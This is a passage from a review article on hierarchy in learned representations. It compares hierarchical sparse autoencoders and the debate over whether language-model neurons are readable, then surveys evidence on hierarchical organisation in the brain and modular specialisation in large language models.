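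A sparsity penalty favours this arrangement, because the two activations sum to less than they would with separate directions. A limit on the number of active latents neither favours nor corrects it, since both latents count as active however much each contributes. Nested dictionaries put some pressure on the animal latent to stay at full strength, because the early latents must also reconstruct the input without the dog latent.

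In every SAE with a usable graph, the correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive on average but negative in many families. A parent that is weaker than its child is not always a fault. For example, a network may identify an egg in a photograph with high confidence but have less confidence that the egg came from a chicken. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect parents to be at least as strong as their children only on average. They suggest that a less sparse SAE whose levels behave consistently might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

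### Comparisons on language models

Latents that fire together in a language model may have nothing else in common. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when the time latent did, so judged by co-firing alone it was a perfect child of the time latent, even though the time latent was barely active on those two words. Another latent had no discernible meaning but fired on about a fifth of all tokens, so the same test made it a parent of almost any other latent.

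The paper therefore also trains a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and requires the parent's and child's directions to both be among the five in the dictionary closest to it. On GPT-2 Small, far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or TopK SAEs.

That ranking did not hold in a comparison by another group. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, developed an SAE called AG-SAE, which lets a latent have several parents or none. For each latent, the method compares sets of possible parents. To qualify, the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's, but the child must still contribute something beyond them. Training then moves the parents' share out of the child's direction. In the example of soft absorption, it would turn 0.3**a** + **d** back into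 **d** and raise the animal latent's activation to compensate. This would not work if the animal latent never fired on dogs, because it would not qualify as a parent of the dog latent.

Shen and colleagues compared five dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. They checked whether each link still held on new text, whether the child added anything to its parents, and whether a language model that was not told the method rated the relation as sensible. The second column below covers links to a single parent, and the third also includes links to several parents where a method allows them.

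| Method | Relation makes sense | Passes all three tests | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77% | 70% | 9% |
| Flat SAE, links added afterwards | 69% | 41% | 51% |
| Luo and colleagues' forest | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Matryoshka, links added afterwards | 30% | 25% | 13% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | 19% | 5% |

The comparison favours AG-SAE, but AG-SAE's designers ran it, and two of the three tests closely resemble the conditions that AG-SAE uses to choose its links, though on different text. The third test, a judgement of meaning, is more independent. On that test, the flat SAE came second, ahead of all three existing designs with levels, although its absorption was far worse than theirs. This evidence suggests that building in levels helps more with keeping general latents intact than with finding relations that make sense. The comparison leaves out matching pursuit and the design of Muchane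 and colleagues, so it gives no text result to compare with the latter's poor result on images.

Having several parents can also be a sign that a latent is a compound entry, like "blue square", that mostly repeats its parents. One AG-SAE latent may be an example. It fires on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal, and its three parents respond to appeals in court, to words such as "appeal" in any sense, and to parties in a lawsuit. The child was active in 442 of the 448 places where all three parents were. Shen and colleagues found that including it reduced the squared error by a further 6% of the total, so it adds some new information, but not much.

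The finished AG-SAE graph has 30,720 latents. About 65% have neither a parent nor a child, though that share depends on the threshold for links. Of the latents with a parent, 24% have more than one, so turning the graph into a tree would mean cutting some of their links.

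## The case for reading the network's own neurons

Researchers produce every dictionary described so far, flat or hierarchical, by training a second network on the first. Some researchers now argue that this step is unnecessary because the first network's neurons are readable after all. The best-known version of this argument is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. He now blames unreadable neurons on design faults in older networks, which overloaded their late layers, and on weak tools, which made those layers look even worse.

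### The cat and the car

Cammarata now thinks that the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars really detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while balls and wheels lower its activation.

Researchers had missed this partly because they studied a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible and then looking at what the image contained. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. In a newer method, Cammarata keeps the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron and also looks at what suppresses it.

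A second famous example was a group of dog neurons that also seemed to carry a signal for cars. In 2020 Olah and Cammarata described this as superposition, in which the network stored the car signal among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. In Leiphone's account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be dogs or cars.

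"V shape" describes the neuron better than "cats or cars" because it correctly predicts the response to a fireboat. It also identifies a single feature that the neuron responds to, but that feature isn't specific to one kind of object, so the neuron's activity alone still doesn't show whether a photograph contains a cat or a car.

### One network at many sizes

Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with changes that later designers introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and the training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When Cammarata retrains the original design today, its deep layers still come out messy, so better tools can't be the whole explanation.

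Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable, but the larger ones had more specific neurons. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead use the same neuron for unrelated things.

Leiphone describes a harsher test of the same prediction. Cammarata cut an early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they detected broader features. One neuron, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

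This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but curves are an easy case. Curves at neighbouring angles clearly belong to one category, while the features a late layer uses to distinguish trucks from mushrooms may not. Curves are also common in photographs, and the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues used superposition only for features that were usually absent. Narrowing a late layer, where each feature is rarer, would be a stronger test of the two explanations.

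If the pattern holds, researchers might also find a hierarchy by comparing networks of different sizes, for example to see how "car" divides into finer concepts. The coarse concepts are in the small networks and the finer ones are in the large networks, though nobody built levels into the networks or the method of reading them. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that a researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary after the network is trained, whereas the number of neurons is part of the network and affects what it learns.

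It would not give a hierarchy inside any one network, though. A large model may have neurons for sports cars and vans but none for cars in general. To find a general car neuron, someone studying that model would have to train smaller relatives of it and match neurons between them, much as Luo and colleagues matched latents between SAEs of four sizes. Even then, the car neuron would show only how the smaller network groups cars.

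### How a neuron grows

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them but means the same as "diy".

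Each step makes sense, but the first and last items have nothing in common. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had packed two unrelated things together. Leiphone gives a similar example from vision, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

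This produces a tree of sorts, but not a taxonomy, because "do it yourself" is not a kind of "diy", and "diy" is not a kind of "iy". "Diy" is linked to "iy" by spelling and to "do it yourself" by meaning. The order also differs from the broad-to-fine learning that Saxe and colleagues derived, since a neuron starts with something narrow and spreads outwards. Both can be true, because their theory has few implications for single neurons.

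A neuron's history explains why it responds to such different things, but it doesn't show which of them is present in a given text, so the rest of the network still has to distinguish them. The explanation may also be spurious, since a patient person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Following the neuron through training reduces that risk, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order.

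### The neurons of a language model

Earlier studies of language models gave little reason to expect interpretable neurons. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives very different figures. They count "poles", because a neuron in most current language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a neuron multiplies two numbers:

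a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the layer's input, and g and u are weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g·x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the activation is within 0.3 of zero in both cases. The layer then adds the activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects and can serve different functions.

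Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata treats these numbers as rough because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. The tools also make mistakes. They gave a Titanic neuron some "unrelated jobs", but often the neuron was detecting that "boat" was the next word. The tools missed this because they looked only at earlier text.

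In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of this judgement with measurement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

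They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for "tornado".

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were predictive. A language model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

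The second test is harder because the description must be accurate enough to predict, token by token, when the neuron fires and how strongly. In the first test, even a vague description like "American places" would usually be enough to tell a Colorado neuron's passages from random text. Both tests focus on strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to have most of the effect on later layers. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

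### How many neurons does a model need?

The 320-neuron figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It found the smallest share of neurons that each model had to keep on each token for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models, which are models without experts:

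| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes all its neurons. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

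Part of the apparent selectivity of an expert's neurons may also come from the router, which has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

For someone trying to read a model, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 for each of its 62 layers, whereas an SAE often describes a layer's activation with about 50 latents. The comparison is unfair to neurons in one respect, because an SAE with 50 active latents also makes errors that raise the loss. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving everything the model predicts, which is how Arora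 and colleagues could trace specific behaviours as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

These counts don't measure whether the neurons can be interpreted. A model could rely on a few neurons that nobody can interpret, or on many that are clear. The 23-model test therefore limits the claim about sparsity but doesn't address Cammarata's 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check that.

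### What a neuron does when it fires

Neurons can look more coherent when researchers study how they affect the model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

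This neuron would be awkward to place in a taxonomy. It would belong under both computer security and religion if we sorted it by the topics that activate it, even though it has only one function. No general concept covering both topics would help to explain the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. In practical tests they report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

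A learned dictionary may still capture concepts that individual neurons do not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder latents were copies of single neurons. The others varied between training runs and did not match how the layer responds to small changes in its input, but they represented many additional interpretable concepts. These other latents may be useful descriptions of the data without being parts of the network's computation.

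Readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. On this view, SAEs trained on the stream address a real problem even if MLP layers don't need them.

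### Objections

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay is too optimistic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability.

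Potts's complaint is weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues released their measurements three weeks later. Hilton's complaint applies whether or not neurons are readable, since we could have a good label for every neuron and still not understand how millions of them together produce an answer.

The choice of test data is another weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. It proposes testing them on nonsense, on new patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

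Some evidence also suggests that crowding can produce mixed neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers let only a few neurons fire at a time. The model's neurons were highly readable, and the paper uses them as a known starting point for tracing how compression makes neurons polysemantic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of neurons only makes concepts coarser, although Cammarata's squeezed layer was in an image model and may not be comparable.

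Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the essay too far, and calls it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. In at least one older network they matter a good deal. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than Inception v1, so its design may be the cause here too. But wherever the meaning lies in combinations, researchers need a way to find the groups, because a list of neurons, like a list of latents, is flat and doesn't show them.

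## How far the brain is organised as a hierarchy

A list of brain areas, like a list of neurons, doesn't show how the parts are organised. Neuroscientists have looked for that organisation in the order in which areas process signals, the grouping of areas into modules, and how brain cells respond to categories of things.

### Ordering the visual areas

The best-known attempt to put areas in order is Felleman and Van Essen's *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (1991). They collected reports of 305 connections among 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex. Almost all the connections that researchers had checked in both directions ran both ways, so knowing that two areas were connected did little to show which came first.

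The cortical layers offered a clue. Researchers trace a connection by injecting a substance that travels along nerve fibres, either forwards to their endings or backwards to the cells that send them. Fibres leaving the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes arrive, tend to end in layer 4, in the middle of the cortex. Fibres returning to V1 avoid that layer. Felleman and Van Essen turned this contrast into a general rule:

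| Direction | Where the sending cells lie | Where the fibres end |
|---|---|---|
| ascending | mostly above layer 4, or both above and below | mainly in layer 4 |
| lateral | both above and below | in all layers about equally |
| descending | mostly below layer 4, or both above and below | mainly outside layer 4 |

They then built the hierarchy from the bottom. V1 sends only ascending connections and receives only descending ones, so it went on the first level. V2 went on the second level because it had only V1 below it. Continuing this way gave ten levels of cortex.

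About 10% of the pathways did not fit cleanly, and Felleman and Van Essen left open whether these were real exceptions or measurement errors. The rule was also fairly loose. An earlier version required ascending connections to start mostly above layer 4, but they relaxed it after finding some that did not. Of the 88 pathways with data on both ends, 39 had a mixed origin, which the new rule allows for connections in any direction.

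A better test is whether a connection that ascends in one direction descends in the other. The rule does not guarantee this, but it held for 65 pairs of areas, with ten possible exceptions. The layers therefore contain a consistent order, at least for areas that connect directly.

### Why the diagram misleads

Many pairs of areas have no known direct connection, so nothing determines which is higher. Suppose V1 lies below A, A below B, and B below the top area. A fifth area, C, connects only to V1 and the top area. C could be below A, level with A, between A and B, level with B, or above B, so there are five possible orderings. Adding a second area with the same connections as C raises the number to 31.

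Hilgetag and Goulas report that hundreds of thousands of orderings fit the real data equally well, each breaking only six of the constraints. V1 and V2 are the only areas that keep the same level in all of these orderings. The ordering that Felleman and Van Essen drew by hand is not among the best.

More precise measurements reduce this problem. In *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network*, D'Souza, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that grading connections on a continuous scale, instead of sorting them into three types, greatly reduces the number of possible orderings in primates. They graded connections among ten mouse visual areas by the density of fibre endings in layers 2 to 4 as a share of the density in layers 1 to 4. In their examples, the share was 0.61–0.88 for connections leaving V1 and 0.14–0.48 for connections returning to it. Between higher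 areas, it was mostly in the middle, at 0.35–0.58.

On average, the more ascending the connection between two areas was in one direction, the more descending it was in the other, though the scatter was wide. D'Souza and colleagues describe the mouse network as five overlapping levels with many lateral connections. So V1 clearly comes first, but the ranking of the areas above it is much less clear.

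Even if the layers gave a unique ordering of areas, signals would not have to pass through every level in turn. V1 sends connections to areas on each of the next four levels, and some connections from the third level go straight to the tenth. A signal could therefore cross the whole diagram through only one intermediate area.

Many areas on different levels of the hierarchy respond to a flash of light almost simultaneously. If signals climbed the levels one at a time, higher areas would respond later. Hilgetag and Goulas compare the diagram with an ordering that ignores cortical layers and ranks each area by the fewest connections between it and the eye. This ordering has far fewer levels, and areas that respond at about the same time share a level, with one exception. A simulation based on the same connections reproduced the measured response times almost perfectly, although it treated ascending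 and descending connections alike.

Hilgetag and Goulas suggest that the layer patterns reflect gradual changes across the cortex in cell density and in how distinct the layers are. Connections between areas with different structure start and end in different layers. On this view, the levels in the diagram are a by-product of those gradients, which is why they are a poor guide to timing.

### Stages of processing in a tree shrew

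Processing still has some order. In *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025) recorded from cells in five cortical areas of the tree shrew, a small mammal closely related to primates. Cells in areas closer to the front of the brain responded to larger parts of the visual field. Responses also came later in V2 than in V1, and later still in the area furthest forward.

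The complexity of what the cells represented did not increase in the same steady way. The researchers showed the animals 1,593 images of animals, faces, body parts and everyday objects. They could identify the objects more accurately from activity in V2, the second cortical stage, than from activity in any other area they tested. The accuracy was about the same as for the back part of the inferior temporal cortex in macaques, a much later stage, and far higher than for macaque V2. Cells that responded strongly to faces also appeared from V2 onwards.

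Both animals therefore seem to have a processing hierarchy, but its depth varies between species. You can't tell from an area's position in the sequence alone whether its cells represent edges or whole objects.

### Modules within modules

Good evidence shows that the brain has densely connected modules, but it is harder to establish whether those modules contain smaller ones. Hilgetag and Goulas note that data confirm modules at some scales, such as in the connections between cortical areas, but that researchers cannot yet map connections at every scale from small circuits to whole systems.

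Brain scans provide some of the most direct evidence for nesting. In *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2009), Meunier, Lambiotte and colleagues scanned 18 people at rest and divided each brain into more than 1,800 regions. They linked regions whose activity rose and fell together, then searched for groups within groups. The largest modules included two in the visual cortex and others that joined the frontal and parietal lobes, and the visual ones had less internal structure. Such algorithms can find nested groups even in random networks, so the agreement between different people's groupings, which averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, matters more than the nesting itself. Regions whose activity rises and falls together also need not be physically connected.

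Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2024), in *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain*, studied physical connections and found a different arrangement. Their algorithm sorts the parts of a network into a sequence of levels so that connections are as dense as possible between neighbouring levels. It uses only the connections, with no information about layers or function.

| Network | Levels found | Steps between the two most distant parts |
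|---|---|---|
| 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 12 | 7 |
| brain regions of the macaque | 16 | 8 |
| 188 brain regions of one person | 12 | 4 |

Many connections in the macaque's 16-level hierarchy must skip levels, because no two regions are more than eight steps apart. If connections ran only between neighbouring levels, getting from the first level to the last would take 15 steps.

In the worm, the early levels contained relatively many sensory neurons and the last levels mostly neurons that control muscles. The algorithm had no information about what the neurons do, so this is good evidence that it found something real. The macaque's levels are harder to interpret. They start in the frontal lobe, pass through the visual areas at the back of the brain at levels 11 to 13, and end in the frontal lobe again, so they do not run from the senses to abstract thought.

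All three networks also had modules, and each module contained its own sequence of levels. Pathak and colleagues call this a "modular hierarchy" and distinguish it from nested modules, in which modules contain smaller modules. The macaque results looked more like those from artificial networks in which each module had an independent sequence than those from networks with one strict sequence running through all the modules. Their paper is therefore evidence for modules and for levels of processing, but not for modules within modules.

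### Categories in the temporal lobe

The evidence on whether the brain represents dogs as a kind of animal comes from what cells respond to, especially in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing on the underside of the brain. Wiring and response times cannot show whether it does.

Kiani, Esteky and colleagues recorded from more than 600 cells while monkeys looked at over 1,000 images (*Object category structure in response patterns of neuronal population in monkey inferior temporal cortex*, 2007). They grouped the images by how similar the responses were across all the cells. The broadest division was between animate and inanimate things. The animate group split into faces, bodies and hands, and the faces split into primate and non-primate faces. Among primate faces, human and monkey faces formed separate groups.

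*Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, compared brain responses to 92 images in monkeys and people. The responses in both species separated animate from inanimate things, with faces and bodies forming smaller groups within the animate category.

The groups are nested, but they do not quite form a taxonomy. Human faces were grouped with monkey faces instead of with human bodies, and a face is a part of an animal rather than a kind of animal. Fish, reptiles and insects also formed a single group, which does not match biological classification. Both results suggest that the grouping depends on visual appearance as well as meaning.

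The grouping method also encourages trees, because it joins the most similar images first and then merges the groups. According to Lanfranchi and colleagues, individual cells in this part of the macaque brain respond in proportion to an image's position along a preferred axis in a space of visual features. Animals and tools could occupy different parts of such a space without any cell or group of cells representing "animal".

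### Losing the specific before the general

Semantic dementia gradually destroys the front of the temporal lobes, and with it people's knowledge of what words and objects mean. Elizabeth Warrington described three patients with this kind of loss in *The selective impairment of semantic memory* (1975). They could often still say something was an animal when they no longer knew which animal it was or what was distinctive about it.

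In *Charting the progression in semantic dementia* (1995), Hodges, Graham and Patterson followed one patient, J.L., over 18 months. At first J.L. named a drawing of a swan correctly. Six months later J.L. called it a "bird", and by the end an "animal". The network studied by Saxe and colleagues learned about living things in roughly the reverse order.

The hub-and-spoke account, which Patterson, Nestor and Rogers set out in *Where do you know what you know?* (2007), explains this pattern without assuming that the brain stores a tree and that the disease destroys it from the tips of the branches. The spokes are regions in different parts of the cortex that handle an object's shape, colour, sound, movement or name. The hub, at the front of both temporal lobes, connects them and represents similar things with similar patterns of activity.

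Suppose the hub's code for each living thing includes one number that differs by 4 between animals and plants, and another that differs by 1 between a canary and a salmon. Damage adds random error to each number, and the rest of the brain chooses the closest match. This is how often it would choose wrongly, if the errors follow a bell curve:

| Typical size of the error | Canary or salmon | Animal or plant |
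|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 45% | 31% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time. The code is a flat list of numbers and the damage affects all of them equally, so the specific distinction fails first only because it is smaller.

The account also fits some drawing errors. When Bozeat and colleagues asked patients to draw an animal from memory shortly after seeing a picture of it, some gave a duck four legs. A damaged pattern for "duck" is closer to the pattern for an average animal, and most animals people draw have four legs. Familiarity probably contributes to the naming results too, since words like "bird" are more common than words like "swan". Researchers still disagree about whether a single hub serves every kind of knowledge.

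### Cells for one person

Deeper in the temporal lobe, some cells are far more specific. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to record from individual cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported a cell that responded to many different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston but not to those of other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

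These are now known as concept cells. They show that the brain can represent a person or thing in a form that does not depend on a particular view, or even on an image. Each cell probably responds to several things, and each concept probably activates many cells. The researchers could test only a small number of images, so they would almost certainly have missed the cell for Aniston if there were only one.

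When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, those things are often associated with each other. In a later test, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. The category "actor" is too broad to explain this, because many other actors did not activate the cell. Kreiman, Koch and Fried reported in 2000 that other cells in the same region respond to broad categories such as animals or faces. The region therefore represents both general and specific things, but nobody has shown that a cell for one animal depends on a cell for animals in general.

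### Routes around the hierarchy

In two recent proposals, researchers accept much of this evidence but deny that hierarchy is the brain's main principle of organisation. In *How deep is the brain?*, Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) propose the shallow brain hypothesis. It starts from the fact that every cortical area, however high in the hierarchy, exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus.

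Suzuki and colleagues' main example is eye movements. In the usual picture, signals pass from V1 to the parietal lobe and then to the frontal eye fields, which direct the gaze. But all three areas also send signals directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements. Relative to the colliculus, the cortex is a single wide layer. Suzuki and colleagues also cite an experiment in which V1 cells that project to the brainstem were necessary for learning to blink at a visual signal. An area at the bottom of the hierarchy can therefore influence behaviour without sending its results to the top.

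*A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* makes a similar argument about perception. It argues that although visual areas are connected in a chain, activity at each stage can contribute to what we see without further processing.

Suzuki and colleagues accept that the cortical hierarchy represents increasingly abstract features, and propose that structures below the cortex combine features from all its levels. It is largely unknown how those structures would choose among so many signals. A recent simulation gives the idea some support. Mendes reports in *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision* that the fast route through lower structures could handle simple decisions, while more complex tasks relied on the deep cortical route. The simulation shows that combining the two routes can work. Two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis were on the simulation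 team.

Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, describe the cortex as a heterarchy, a system whose parts have no single fixed ranking. They propose that every cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide, learns models of whole objects by combining sensory input with information about how the eye or finger is moving. Higher regions would then not be needed to assemble objects from edges.

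On this theory, the hierarchical connections represent part-whole relations. When you look at a logo on a cup, a lower region recognises the logo while a higher one recognises the cup, and the connections between them record which point on the logo lies at which point on the cup. The same two regions could represent a dog and its head, then a moment later the head as the whole and an eye as its part. Two levels of cortex could therefore represent a part-whole hierarchy of any depth.

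Hawkins and colleagues point out that V2 receives direct input from the thalamus, and that the lowest areas of the visual, auditory and touch hierarchies connect to each other. They also cite the tree shrew results as evidence that early areas represent complex objects, but these results support the theory only in part. Strongly face-selective cells first appeared in V2, while the theory predicts representations of whole objects in V1 as well. The theory's central prediction is that when someone attends to part of an object, two neighbouring regions represent the whole and the part at the same time. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and they have not yet built a working model that learns objects made of other objects as the theory describes.

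### Which kinds of hierarchy the brain has

The best-supported claim of hierarchy in the brain is that the visual system processes input in a rough order. V1 comes first, and cells further along tend to respond later and to larger parts of the scene. Even the shallow brain hypothesis includes this order. Researchers disagree about how many distinct levels there are, how much behaviour depends on passing signals up through them, and whether early areas are limited to simple features. The theory of Hawkins and colleagues is the main challenge to that last assumption, and so far the least tested.

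There is strong evidence that the brain has modules, but the evidence for modules within modules is weaker and depends on the scale and method used. The brain also clearly distinguishes broad categories from narrow ones, and disease can remove the narrow distinctions first. But graded similarity between patterns of activity could explain both findings. There is little evidence that the brain has a separate part for each category, with the parts for narrow categories inside the parts for broader ones.

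## Where artificial networks resemble the brain

In people, different brain networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report that these functions are divided among the neurons of language models in a similar way. This is the best evidence so far that language models develop brain-like functional specialisation, the use of largely separate units for different kinds of task. Some researchers build networks with brain-like modules, but nobody designed the specialisation into these models.

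### Four kinds of task

Han and colleagues tested six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning, which covered arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints. Nine were about physical outcomes, such as whether an object floats, and nine were about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

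Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" has to continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". A method called attribution patching uses these pairs to give every neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × g

Here g is how much the model's preference for the original's answer grows per unit of extra activation in that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and g is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes the two nouns equally well but has no influence on the verb has a g of zero, so it scores zero.

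The score only estimates the effect of actually replacing the neuron's activation, because g describes small changes. But the method scores all the neurons at once, while replacing them one by one would take more than a million runs for each question.

For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that used only these overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that largely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

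They then tested whether the neurons mattered, using ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. During that run, they gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered version of the question and left the other neurons alone. This is how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Matching brain network | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
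|---|---|---|---|
| Language | language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | multiple demand | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | intuitive physics | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | theory of mind | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning strongly affects the within-domain average because its 20 tasks supply about two-thirds of those pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The social result is the weakest, and the difference between the loss within that domain and the cross-domain loss was not statistically significant.

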